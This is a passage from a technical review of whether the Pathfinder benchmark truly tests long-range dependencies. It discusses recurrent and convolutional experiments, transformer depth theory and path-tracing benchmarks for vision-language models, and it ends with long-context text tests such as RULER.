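It helped most on longer paths. With 80 steps, the networks scored above 0.90 on paths of 14, 20 and 25 paddles, after training on each length. Networks trained the usual way did poorly on the longer paths because they couldn't run for enough steps. In another experiment, 300 steps with kernels only 3 pixels wide worked nearly as well on 14-paddle paths as six steps with 15-pixel kernels. So an hGRU can make up for small kernels by running for more steps, provided the training method can handle them.

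However, the method isn't suited to flattened images. The hGRU receives the whole image at every step, so it can forget its earlier states. A network that reads one pixel at a time has to keep the earlier pixels in its state, and a contracting update would gradually erase them. If differences between states shrink by 10% per step, only 12% is left after 20 steps, before the network has finished one row.

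*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) introduces supervised memory training, a method for recurrent networks. A transformer first learns to compress the past into a fixed-size memory from which a second network can predict the future. The recurrent network then learns only to produce the next memory from the current one and the new input. The error signal doesn't have to travel back through thousands of steps, so it can't vanish on the way. In a shorter training stage afterwards, the recurrent network runs on its own memories and learns to correct the drift that builds up.

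The researchers applied this training method to flattened images of handwritten digits and sketches, where the network predicts the next pixel. To continue a stroke, the network has to remember white pixels from earlier rows, as it would in a flattened Pathfinder image. Networks trained this way generated much better images than those trained with backpropagation through time. The task doesn't require the network to decide whether two distant points are connected, so good results on it don't guarantee success on Pathfinder.

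Other methods speed up training without changing what the network learns. Parallel Newton methods start with a guess for all the states in a sequence and correct them together over several rounds, instead of computing them one after another. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) includes a test with a gated recurrent unit on sequences of 17,984 steps, slightly longer than those in Path-X. Training took 11 hours with the exact version and 4 hours with an approximate one, with similar accuracy throughout. This makes it practical to train older recurrent networks at the length of Path-X, but their gradients can still vanish.

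### Is a comparison with pretraining fairer?

Amos and colleagues argue that researchers should pretrain every model before comparing designs. Almost everyone who uses transformers pretrains them, so training from scratch tests them under conditions that rarely occur. Pretraining only on the task's own data also keeps the comparison fair, because no model benefits from a larger or better dataset.

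Pretraining greatly reduces the differences between designs. When both models are trained from scratch, S4 leads the larger transformer by nearly 18 points on Pathfinder and 12 on Path-X. With self-pretraining, the lead shrinks to less than 1 point on Pathfinder and 4 on Path-X. Attention can therefore handle these tasks, despite the original scores.

The Long Range Arena excluded pretraining so that scores would reflect a model's design, and a design that makes a task easier to learn from labels has an advantage. Pretraining hides that advantage by giving every model another way to learn the image layout. In the DLR results, a randomly initialized recurrence scores 94.59% with pretraining and S4 scores 96.94%, so it is hard to tell from these scores why S4 could learn from the labels alone and the other model couldn't.

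Pretraining isn't a neutral addition, because filling in a broken line is close to the first half of the Pathfinder task, and pretraining on photographs didn't have the same effect. The ranking can also change depending on what is hidden, how long pretraining lasts and which position encoding is used. Pretraining for 200 passes and then training on the labels for 100 takes three times as long as training on the labels alone.

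A high score after pretraining shows that a design can do the task and that some training method can find a solution, while a from-scratch score shows whether training on the task's labels alone is enough to find one. The pretrained score is therefore evidence against the claim that transformers can't capture distant dependencies. The from-scratch score is the right evidence for judging whether state space models learn Path-X more easily, although the transformer's 84.72% makes the difference smaller than most papers suggest.

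Miralles-González and colleagues want benchmarks to measure these two abilities separately, with a standard way to prevent overfitting. This was difficult in their own experiments, where they dealt with overfitting on Pathfinder by adding two more sets of labelled images. A more direct approach would be to train S4 and a transformer on increasing numbers of labelled Pathfinder images, with and without pretraining. If the transformer caught up as the labels increased, its weakness would be in learning from limited data. If it levelled off below S4 even with pretraining and plenty of labels, its design would be the more likely cause.

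## How much distance Pathfinder accuracy requires

According to *Long Range Arena*, a model must find the marked line and trace it from end to end to solve Pathfinder. One way to check this is to limit the distance over which two pixels can interact inside the model. If accuracy stays high, the task doesn't need long-distance interactions.

Miralles-González and colleagues ran this test on every Long Range Arena task except Path-X, using small convolutional networks. A kernel of size 5 combines each element with the two before and the two after it. After the last layer, the network averages its features over all positions and computes its answer from the average. Every part of the input can therefore contribute to the answer, but only elements within the same receptive field can interact before the averaging.

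The table shows accuracy in percent. The networks for Text and Retrieval had four layers and the others had six.

| Kernel size | Text | Retrieval | Image | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 46.63 | 45.24 | 51.80 |
| 7 | 90.61 | 90.48 | 49.05 | 49.26 | 51.42 |
| 11 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 64.47 | 50.59 | 51.56 |
| 21 | 90.26 | 89.71 | 70.25 | 52.28 | 52.01 |
| 31 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 79.84 | 52.93 | 51.20 |
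| 61 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 83.62 | 52.73 | 72.28 |
| MEGA, for comparison | 90.43 | 91.25 | 90.44 | 63.14 | 96.01 |

On Text, kernels of size 5 come within 1.5 points of MEGA. Four layers reach eight characters in each direction, so the network classifies a film review from snippets of 17 characters, or about three words. Kernels of size 7 match MEGA, and wider ones do no better. Size 61 is about 5 points worse than size 7, probably because the extra weights make overfitting easier.

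Pathfinder shows the opposite pattern. Kernels up to size 31 leave the network near chance, and only size 61 clearly improves accuracy. A size-61 kernel reaches 30 positions in each direction, less than one 32-pixel row, but six layers together reach 180 positions, or 5.6 rows. Each final feature can therefore depend on up to 361 of the 1,024 pixels, a band of about 11 rows. With size-31 kernels, the band is less than six rows high.

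The row width may explain why accuracy jumps between sizes 31 and 61. A kernel has to be at least 33 positions wide to cover both a pixel and the one directly below it, and the smaller kernels are all narrower than that. Most of the networks with smaller kernels could still connect the two pixels through several layers, but they apparently didn't learn to. Comparing sizes 31 and 33 would test this explanation. Even size 61 doesn't quite cover a 3 by 3 patch, which spans 67 positions.

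The network's filters were also more limited on Pathfinder than on the other tasks. Each one combined only four of the 128 features at every position it covered, rather than all of them. The network might have scored higher with full filters.

The near-chance scores suggest that local shortcuts in the small images help little. If the test set has 20,000 images, scores of 51.2% to 52.0% are three to six standard errors above 50%. There may be a weak local cue, or one answer may be slightly more common in the test set, but either would add only about two points. Larger patches could still contain useful cues. A 9 by 9 patch spans 265 positions, which fits inside the receptive field of the size-61 network but not of the others, so some of the 72.28% could come from cues of that size.

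### Adjusting for chance

Miralles-González and colleagues report each score as a share of MEGA's, which gives 75% for the largest kernel on Pathfinder. But by this measure, a model that guesses at random gets 52%. Chance-adjusted accuracy subtracts the 50% that guessing would earn from both scores:

(72.28 − 50) / (96.01 − 50) = 22.28 / 46.01 ≈ 48%

If each model solves some images and guesses on the rest, the small-kernel network's score of 72.28% means that it solves about 45% of the images, about half as many as MEGA, whose score of 96.01% means that it solves 92%.

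The table compares the two measures for kernels of size 61, using 10% as chance for Image and 50% for the other tasks.

| Task | Share of MEGA's accuracy | Chance-adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 98% | 95% |
| Text | 94% | 88% |
| Image | 92% | 92% |
| Pathfinder | 75% | 48% |

With kernels of size 5, the chance-adjusted share is 96% on Text and 4% on Pathfinder.

ListOps scores are harder to adjust for chance because the answers are not equally common. The answer is usually 0 if the outermost operation is a minimum and 9 if it is a maximum. Miralles-González and colleagues calculate that always answering 0 or always answering 9 scores about 17%, and that choosing between 0, 4 and 9 according to the outermost operation scores about 36%. These figures match the two groups of transformer scores from 2020, so those transformers may have learned little more than these strategies.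 The size-61 network gets 80% of MEGA's adjusted score on ListOps if the baseline is 10%, but 62% if it is 36%.

Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that most of the performance on the Long Range Arena comes from short-range dependencies. This describes Text and Retrieval well and Image fairly well, but it doesn't fit Pathfinder. They note that Pathfinder seems to depend least on very short distances, and they recommend synthetic tasks of this kind for future benchmarks.

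The experiment also omits Path-X, where six layers of size-61 kernels would reach only 1.4 rows in each direction. The kernels would need to be about 16 times as wide to cover the same share of the image as in the small version.

### Smoothness and locality in attention

In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) found that a preference for nearby elements helps, which seems odd if Pathfinder needs long distances. They looked for features shared by S4, MEGA, SGConv and similar models and settled on two. The kernels' weights shrink with distance, which SGConv's designers had already listed as a condition for good results, and the kernels are smooth, so neighbouring positions get similar weights.

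Zimerman and Wolf built both features into a transformer, which they call LaS, for local and smooth. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the ordinary attention score between position *i* and an earlier position *j*. LaS changes attention in two steps:

1. It multiplies the score by exp(−α(*i* − *j*)), where α is a fixed number that differs between attention heads. One head has α = 0 and so has no preference for nearby positions.
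2. After converting the scores into attention weights, it replaces each weight with the average over a few neighbouring positions.

The first step moves distant pixels' scores toward zero, whether positive or negative, rather than simply hiding those pixels, so a distant pixel can't stand out as much. The effect seems mild on Pathfinder. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* (2023), lists a setting of 0.001 for the range of α. If this is the largest value, the step multiplies the score by 0.97 for the pixel directly above and still by 0.36 for a pixel at the other end of the image.

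On Pathfinder, the second step averages over three positions. If a pixel attends to the one directly above it, the averaging spreads some of that attention to the first pixel's upper-left and upper-right neighbours. Smoothing along the sequence therefore suits a flattened image reasonably well.

LaS scored 81.62% on Pathfinder, compared with 71.40% for the plain transformer of 2020. Its two biases, fading and smoothing, may not account for the whole gain, because Zimerman and Wolf copied the older score and their own model has six layers instead of four. They also didn't test the biases separately on Pathfinder. On the other four small tasks, a version with only fading averaged 63.16%, one with only smoothing 66.00%, and one with both 68.52%.

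Those tests used a version of LaS that needs less computation because it divides the sequence into fixed blocks of 128 positions, with no attention between blocks. On Pathfinder, a block is a strip of four rows. Adding layers can't help, because no layer passes information between strips. Accuracy fell from 81.62% to 54.61% on Pathfinder but hardly changed on Text, from 79.28% to 79.11%. The small-kernel experiment showed the same contrast with a different type of model.

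Long convolutions also benefit from smoothness. In *Simple Hardware-Efficient Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling* (2023), kernels with freely learned weights averaged 17.1 points lower on the Long Range Arena without regularisation methods such as kernel smoothing. These biases seem to make up for limited data, since freely learned kernels did well on Pathfinder when Miralles-González and colleagues added easier training images.

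The same biases can hurt when a model has to pick one particular element out of a sequence, which Zimerman and Wolf tested with a task called Select. Ordinary attention scored an R² of 0.971 (1 is perfect), and LaS scored 0.783. A change that improves Pathfinder accuracy can therefore make a model worse at direct retrieval over a distance, which is a reason to treat the two abilities separately.

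### Connectedness as repeated local steps

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a single round of local evidence isn't enough to judge whether a figure is connected. They studied devices that examine many windows of limited size, add up a score from each and compare the total with a threshold. No choice of scores lets such a device classify every figure correctly.

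Their argument carries over to Pathfinder. Take two long dashed lines, A and B, with one circle at a left end and the other at a right end. There are four possible images, and the answer is "yes" if both circles are on A or both are on B. Suppose that no window is wide enough to contain both ends. Let *L*ᴬ and *L*ᴮ be the total score from windows at the left when the circle there is on A or on B, and define *R*ᴬ and *R*ᴮ in the same way for the right. The other windows look the same in all four images, so their scores can be included in the threshold *T*. The device then needs

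*L*ᴬ + *R*ᴬ > *T* and *L*ᴮ + *R*ᴮ > *T*

for the "yes" images, and

*L*ᴬ + *R*ᴮ < *T* and *L*ᴮ + *R*ᴬ < *T*

for the "no" images. Adding the first pair gives a total above 2*T* for the four scores, and adding the second pair gives a total below 2*T* for the same four scores, which is impossible.

The small-kernel networks come close to this design because they average local features before classifying the input. A nonlinear output layer could combine the averages in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. But the proof explains why averaging works so much better on Text than on Pathfinder. A model can add up the positive and negative phrases in a review, while a circle on line A counts toward "yes" or "no" depending on where the other circle is.

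The limitation disappears if the windows can pass on their results. A simple procedure marks the paddle next to one circle, then repeatedly marks any paddle that continues a marked one until nothing changes. The answer is "yes" if the paddle next to the other circle is marked at the end. Each step involves only neighbouring paddles, but a path of 14 paddles takes 13 steps.

A model with a local bias can therefore solve a task whose answer depends on distant pixels. It needs to learn to recognise one link, which is a local pattern, and then repeat this enough times to follow the path. In the small-kernel experiment, the number of layers limited how many times the network could do this. Linsley and colleagues' recurrent networks did not have that limit, and with 300 steps they traced 14-paddle paths using kernels only 3 pixels wide.

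Some systems build in the repetition by hand. In Li, Huang and Naik's *Scallop* (2023), a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules, a convolutional network detects the circles and the dashes that link neighbouring points. A four-line program then works out whether the links connect the circles. *Lobster* (2025), a faster system of the same type, writes the rule like this:

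- There is a path from *x* to *y* if there is a link from *x* to *y*.
- There is also a path from *x* to *y* if there is a path from *x* to some point *z* and a link from *z* to *y*.

The training data contains only the usual yes-or-no labels. Scallop calculates how a change in each link's probability would affect the final answer, so the network can learn to detect links without any labels for them.

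Li and colleagues report that adding the rule raised accuracy by 4% over the convolutional network alone, and that the combination outperformed S4. On a harder version of the task, *Lobster* reports 49.80% for a purely neural model and 89.46% for the combination. The rule makes no mistakes, so the remaining errors must come from the links the network detects. These errors add up along a path. If the network detected each link with 99% reliability and the errors were independent, a chain of 13 links would be complete only 88% of the time.

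But the comparison with S4 may not be fair. *Dolphin* (2024), which divides the task in the same way, uses 539,459 training images and 59,940 test images. The total is almost exactly 600,000, the size of all three difficulty levels combined, and Li and colleagues also report 600,000. If these systems trained and tested on all three levels, they had more data than S4 and easier test images. The convolutional network can also use the whole image to detect a link, so the results don't prove that local evidence is enough.

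### How many layers a transformer needs

A transformer would need one layer per link to follow a path one link at a time, but it can use fewer layers by joining longer pieces. Recent theory on graph connectivity shows how many layers this saves. In the graph connectivity problem, the input lists which points are directly linked, and the model has to say whether a chain of links joins two given points. For Pathfinder, the points would be paddles.

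Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. Let *B*ₜ(*i*, *j*) mean that a chain of at most 2ᵗ links joins *i* and *j*. Then *B*ₜ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if *B*ₜ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₜ(*k*, *j*) are both true for some point *k*. Each round doubles the length of the chains and takes two layers.

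The construction needs 34 layers for the 150 paddles of an original Pathfinder image, including 18 for preparation and output. It also needs about 3.4 million blank positions to hold intermediate results, so it proves what a transformer can represent but is not a practical design. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size.

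*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise limit, proving that a simplified transformer with *L* layers and no negative weights can handle chains of up to 3ᴸ links and no more. Each layer can triple the model's reach. If every point has information about others up to *k* links away, attention can match two points up to 2*k* links apart because their surroundings overlap. One point then copies the other's information, which extends another *k* links. Networks trained without the restriction on weights had the same limits of 9 links for two layers and 27 for three.

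By this count, three layers are enough for the 13 links of a 14-paddle path. The transformers tested on Pathfinder in 2020 had four layers. Even if they had to follow the line pixel by pixel, four layers could cover 81 steps, more than twice the width of the small image, so too little depth is unlikely to explain their low scores. But the theory assumes that the model receives a list of the links, while a Pathfinder model has to find them first. This fits the finding that transformers have trouble learning from labels alone to attend to neighbouring pixels.

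Width can partly replace depth. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves, assuming an unproven conjecture, that depth must grow with the logarithm of the longest chain if the model is much narrower than the chain is long. The proof uses the problem of telling one large ring of points from two smaller rings, which resembles Pathfinder in that every point has two neighbours and only the overall arrangement differs. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) shows that a fixed number of layers is enough for this type of problem if the width grows in proportion to the number of points. A typical Pathfinder transformer has at least 100 features per position and the paths have 14 paddles or fewer, so a bound for very long chains has little relevance to it.

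A model with enough layers may still learn the wrong method. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points, and the models got almost all of these graphs right. The models got almost none right when the graphs consisted of two separate chains of ten points, even though each chain had nine links, the most that two layers can handle. They had learned to predict a connection between points with many links, which usually works in random graphs.

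Ye and colleagues traced this to training graphs with chains longer than the model could handle. The model can't solve these graphs properly, so training rewards it for using a shortcut. When they removed such graphs, the transformers learned a method that also worked on the two chains. Removing too many graphs also hurt results. A one-layer model, which can handle three links, did best overall when the training data included chains of three links but none longer.

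Pathfinder's two main paths are much like two separate chains, and counting links doesn't help because both have the same structure. But the result suggests that a shallow model's score could depend on the mix of path lengths in its training data. Training the same shallow transformer with and without the longest paths in that data would test this.

### Distance that comes from the layout

Some of the distance in flattened Pathfinder comes from the way the model receives the image. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that long-range dependencies in general may belong to a combination of layout and model instead of the task itself. Wei calls such a dependency a mirage if it meets two conditions:

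- It disappears with a different layout and model.
- With that layout and model, the task needs a simpler rule, measured by the number of learned parameters, and the solution generalises better.

Wei's example is multiplying binary numbers. When the digits form a single row, a carry can affect digits far away. Wei instead puts the product of every pair of digits into a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. A convolutional network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network got every tested multiplication right, up to 4,096 bits. Transformers and a Mamba model given the same grid also learned the single step but failed when they had to repeat it on larger numbers.

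Wei's network had more help than a Pathfinder model, which gets only one label per image. The grid already contains the products of the digits, and training showed the network the correct result of each step. Wei also tested only binary multiplication and doesn't claim that every long-range dependency is a mirage.

In flattened Pathfinder, the gap of 32 or 128 positions between vertical neighbours clearly meets the first condition, because it disappears as soon as the model receives a two-dimensional image. The evidence on the second condition is mixed:

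- With the same basic design, Knigge and colleagues' network made about half as many errors with a two-dimensional kernel as with a one-dimensional one.
- The saving in parameters is less clear. The hGRU's main kernel has about 73,000 independent weights, but a version of S4D with fewer than 200,000 parameters learned the flattened Path-X images.
- Recurrent networks that receive the image in two dimensions can follow somewhat longer paths than those in training. A comparison would require testing S4 on longer paths too.

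Any fixed arrangement of the pixels will put the two circles far apart in some images, because the circles can be almost anywhere. The pixels that connect them also change from image to image. Multiplication is different because one grid brings the right digits together for every pair of numbers.

Wei would not count this as a long-range dependency either, as long as the information travels from cell to cell in small steps. But as Wei acknowledges, local steps can compute anything that is computable, so long-range dependencies can always be eliminated in this sense. Whether a dependency is a mirage then depends entirely on the second condition. If a long-range dependency means that the right answer depends on distant parts of the input, Pathfinder has one in any layout. Flattening adds a second difficulty because the model must also recover the rows.

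### Controls that would isolate distance

A low Pathfinder score could come from the distance between the circles, the layout, the length of the path, the clutter or a lack of training images. Separating these causes means changing one at a time. The table lists what each control would require and how far researchers have got.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Tests so far |
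|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between circles | How far apart the circles are | Path length and clutter | None of the model studies above |
| Layout | The order in which the model reads the pixels | The picture | One- and two-dimensional kernels compared by Knigge and colleagues |
| Sequence length | The number of pixels, by enlarging the same image | The picture | None of the studies above |
| Path length | The number of paddles in the main paths | The distractors | Only together with changes in clutter |
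| Clutter | The number or length of distractors | The main paths | Only together with changes in path length |
| Sample size | The number of training images | The difficulty of the images | Zimerman and Wolf |

Path length and clutter change together in the original images, and the three difficulty levels of the Long Range Arena also differ in both, according to Miralles-González and colleagues. Generating images with 14-paddle main paths and two-paddle distractors would start to separate the two, since the program that draws the images already handles both lengths.

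Sample size is the control with the most evidence. Zimerman and Wolf found that LaS became more accurate on Pathfinder, Image, Text and ListOps as they trained it on more examples. They also report that large transformers reached nearly 100% accuracy when the training data included the validation images. A model trained this way can memorise the answers, so its accuracy is little evidence that it can trace a line. But together the two results support their view that transformers mainly have trouble generalising from limited data.

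Comparing the small images with Path-X doesn't isolate sequence length, because the larger images are also clearer and may differ in other ways. Turning every pixel of each 32 by 32 image into a 4 by 4 square would be a cleaner test, since the picture would stay the same but the sequence would be 16 times as long. If a model did well on the small images and failed on the enlarged ones, neither the paths nor the clutter could explain the failure.

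To test how much layout matters, researchers have scrambled the pixels of images other than Pathfinder's, using the same rearrangement for every image. The effect varies between models: on handwritten digits, scrambling lowers S4's accuracy from 99.63% to 98.70% and that of a long short-term memory network from 98.90% to 95.11%, according to figures that Zimerman and Wolf collected.

Pathfinder allows a milder version of this test that needs no new training. Rotating an image by 90 degrees leaves the path, the clutter and the answer unchanged, but two circles 20 positions apart in the same row end up 640 positions apart in the same column. The program draws paths in random directions, so both orientations should be equally common in the training data. Researchers could pick test images with both circles in the same row, rotate them, and compare the two scores. Any consistent drop would measure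 how much the extra distance in the sequence reduces accuracy.

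## Tests of distant dependencies in pretrained language and vision-language models

Researchers train a Pathfinder model on many thousands of labelled images before testing it. They usually test large pretrained models without this training, by giving the model an image or a text with a question. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text, can attempt path tracing this way.

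### Following a wire through a diagram

In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (May 2025) tested vision-language models on a task called Circuit Connections. Each image shows a board with numbered ports, 4 to 10 components, and wires between them. The model has to name the component that a given port connects to.

The task has three versions. In the first, every wire has its own colour, so a model can match the colours at the two ends and ignore everything in between. In the second, the wires share five colours, so colour still narrows down the options. Only the third, in which all the wires are the same colour, forces a model to follow the wire.

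Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best single-colour score, 27%. Berman and Deng put chance at 14.3%, or one in seven, because the diagrams have seven components on average. But guessing would score about 15.7%, because the diagrams with few components are much easier to guess. With 125 images the standard error is about 4 points, so Gemini did better than chance. A human evaluator scored 99.5% on the five-colour version.

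On single-colour images, Gemini's odds of answering correctly fell by about 41% with each crossing with another wire and by about 57% with each extra 100 pixels between the wire's two ends. A model that traces wires inaccurately would show this pattern, but a model that guesses a nearby component would also do worse on long wires. Berman and Deng could not tell which of these the best models were doing.

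*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the task, in which all wires are the same colour and none cross or overlap. Coloured dots mark each wire at regular intervals. The model has to list the dots in order and then name the component, so a wrong answer shows where it left the wire. The test has 50 images with 354 wires, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

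They also designed a task called Swirl, in which each image contains a single spiral with eight dots of different colours. The line is always the same length, but the number of turns varies from 1.4 to 2.7. More turns bring neighbouring parts of the line closer together.

The study first appeared in May 2026, and its current version includes Kimi-K3, which its developers described in July. The table shows the percentage of completely correct answers, averaged over three runs. Some circuit scores are calculated from the published error counts.

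| Model | Circuit | Swirl, few turns | Swirl, medium | Swirl, many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini3-Flash | 76.7 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 48.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.5 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 94.7 | 69.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4 | 81.3 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.6 | 87.0 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| People | Not tested | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |

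In 40% to 54% of each model's errors on the circuits, the model jumped to a nearby wire and kept following it. In another 19% to 41%, it was wrong from the first dot, so it may never have found the right wire.

Swirl separates the length of a path from the closeness of its neighbours, which Pathfinder doesn't do, but it doesn't isolate closeness completely. A simple spiral of length *L* with *T* turns that starts at its center has a gap between turns of roughly *L*/(π*T*²) and an outer radius of roughly *L*/(π*T*). Going from 1.6 turns to 2.45 at the same length cuts the gap by more than half, but it also shrinks the spiral's radius by about a third, so the line bends more sharply.

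Low resolution doesn't seem to be the main problem. Doubling the width and height of the hardest images raised GPT-5.4's score from 20.3% to 22.0% and Kimi-K3's from 8.7% to 16.0%, but Gemini3-Flash did slightly worse.

### Crossings and nearby lines

Models score higher on *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, April 2026), which has more complicated paths. Each path is made of straight segments with a coloured symbol at every corner, and the model has to list the symbols from start to finish. The benchmark varies the number of corners, the number of times the path crosses itself, and how much it winds, measured as its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A second set of images adds nearby lines as distractors.

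The table shows results for the 6,192 images without distractors. A model can get most symbols right and still fail to produce the complete sequence.

| Model | Complete sequences correct, in percent | Individual symbols correct, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automatic reasoning | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 62.6 |
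| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2 | 41.9 |

Crossings reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy was fairly stable up to the first crossing, then fell sharply at the next symbol, where the model had to choose which line to follow. Distractor lines had a weaker effect, which grew as the path passed more of them.

GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% here but 51.8% on circuits with no crossings. This may be because the symbols in TraversalBench sit at the corners, so a model only has to follow a straight segment from one symbol to the next. The circuit wires can turn between dots and run close to other wires.

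Petrova and colleagues also found that models did better on paths running from left to right than on those running from right to left. The models' scores therefore depend partly on a bias toward familiar reading order, which is unrelated to distance. Models trained from scratch on Pathfinder cannot have learned this bias from text, because their training data contains none.

### Why the models lose the path

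To find the cause, Hong and colleagues reduced the task to one straight line with four dots and then added one or two parallel lines. They used two smaller models whose internal states they could examine. Qwen3-VL-8B traced the single line correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to 98% with one neighbouring line and 28% with a line on each side. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 99% to 87% and then to 33%.

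A neighbouring line causes errors because the model can follow it by mistake. Clutter alone has little effect. When Hong and colleagues kept the extra dots but removed the lines connecting them, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99%.

Hong and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal state. A probe could always identify the colour of the current dot from Qwen's vision encoder, the part that processes the image. But accuracy in predicting the colour of the *next* dot on the line was 57.0% with a single line, and it fell to 48.4% with one neighbouring line and 36.6% with two. Guessing would score about 14%. They conclude that information about how the line continues is already weaker before it reaches the language part of the model.

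The probe results don't fully explain the errors. With the extra dots but no extra lines, the next-dot probe scored only 46.6%, lower than with one neighbouring line, yet the model traced the line almost perfectly. The models also fail at different points. With two neighbouring lines, Qwen named the first dot correctly only 64% of the time, so about half of its lost accuracy came from starting on the wrong line. InternVL started correctly 94% of the time and lost the line later.

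Neighbouring lines did more harm when they resembled the target. If they ran parallel to it and repeated two of its colours, Qwen scored 76.7%. If they had different colours and directions, it scored 99.7%. Hong and colleagues compared this with the attention in the vision encoder, using the measure

*a*(2→3) − ½[*a*(2→*n*₁) + *a*(2→*n*₂)]

Here *a*(2→3) is the attention from the second dot on the target line to the third, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the competing dots on the two neighbouring lines. The measure was lowest when the lines were most alike. This fits the drop in accuracy but doesn't prove that weak attention causes it.

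### What helps and what doesn't

Larger models did only slightly better. Probes on larger vision encoders in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 families gave about the same results as probes on smaller ones, and increasing model size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters brought modest gains on Swirl. Written instructions for tracing a line also helped little, even when the model wrote them itself. The models could describe a sensible procedure but didn't carry it out reliably.

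Extra reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.4's score by 55.5 points on the most tightly wound spirals, while most other models gained little. GPT-5.4 used about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the easiest spirals and 3,443 on the hardest. Its reasoning also changed from listing the dots in sequence to dividing the spiral into rings and working out how they connect. Using rings is a legitimate way to solve the puzzle, but it depends on knowing that the line is a spiral, so it might not help with an irregular path.

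On a set of hard images in TraversalBench, GPT-5.4 solved 47.3%, while GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, solved 57.5%. Pro answered only 60.4% of the images, but 95.2% of those answers were right, so most of its failures came from not finishing.

Hong and colleagues did not train any of the models to trace paths. Training is the obvious next step, since even ordinary convolutional networks learn Pathfinder from enough labelled images. Until someone tries it, the results show only what these models could do when prompted. Newer models may already do better.

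### Retrieval and chains in text

The best-known test for long texts is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. It hides one fact in a long text and asks for it at the end. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a larger benchmark around this idea. One of their items works like this:

1. The model receives a long series of essays.
2. Somewhere among them is a sentence giving 12345 as the magic number for "long-context".
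3. The question at the end asks for the magic number for "long-context".
4. The model has to find the matching words and copy the number next to them.

Hsieh and colleagues compare this with associative recall, an older test whose input is almost entirely pairs. For example, the model reads "A 4, B 7, C 1" and then "B", and has to answer 7.

Unlike Pathfinder, both tests require the model to store arbitrary content exactly and find it again by name. In RULER the number can have seven digits, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed. But the model needs only one link between the question and the fact, and it can ignore everything in between. RULER makes the search harder by adding similar facts with other names, or by asking for several numbers at once. In the hardest version, the whole haystack consists of these similar facts.

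RULER also has a chained task, variable tracking. Among long stretches of filler, the model might find these statements:

- X1 = 12345 and Y1 = 54321
- X2 = X1 and Y2 = Y1
- X3 = X2 and Y3 = Y2

The task is to find every variable with the value 12345. X1 has it directly, X2 gets it from X1, and X3 from X2, so the answer is X1, X2 and X3.

This task is the closest text equivalent of Pathfinder, with the two chains in place of the two main paths. Consecutive paddles in Pathfinder lie side by side, but consecutive statements here can be thousands of words apart, so the model has to match their names over that distance. It also has to list the whole chain, whereas Pathfinder only requires a yes-or-no answer.

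The usual settings make the task much easier than the example. According to *Expansion Span* (2024), the default is one chain with four hops. Every variable in the text then has the same value, so a model could answer correctly by listing all the names it finds. Adding a second chain wouldn't fully solve this, because RULER's scoring checks whether the right names are present but doesn't penalise extra ones.

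The full RULER benchmark has 13 tasks, including finding the most frequent words in a list and answering questions about documents mixed with irrelevant ones. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all were almost perfect on the basic needle test, but only half performed satisfactorily on RULER as a whole at that length.

Two later benchmarks make the needle test harder. BABILong, by Yuri Kuratov and colleagues (2024), scatters several facts through a long text, and the model has to combine them. To say where an object is, the model might need to find who picked it up and where that person went afterwards. NoLiMa, by Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025), avoids shared words between the question and the needle. If the text places someone beside the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who has been to Paris, searching for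 "Paris" won't help. The model has to know from its training that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while Pathfinder requires no such knowledge.

Tests on real documents trade some control for realism. *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,934 questions about legal cases, company reports, game records and computer code, in texts of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. In one chained task, the model receives an entire code repository and must determine how many calls separate two functions.

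The best of ten models in the main comparison, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 59.2% overall in October 2025. The score reflects more than reasoning over long texts, because He and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model, which could remove the evidence needed for the answer.

### Whether long-text measures agree

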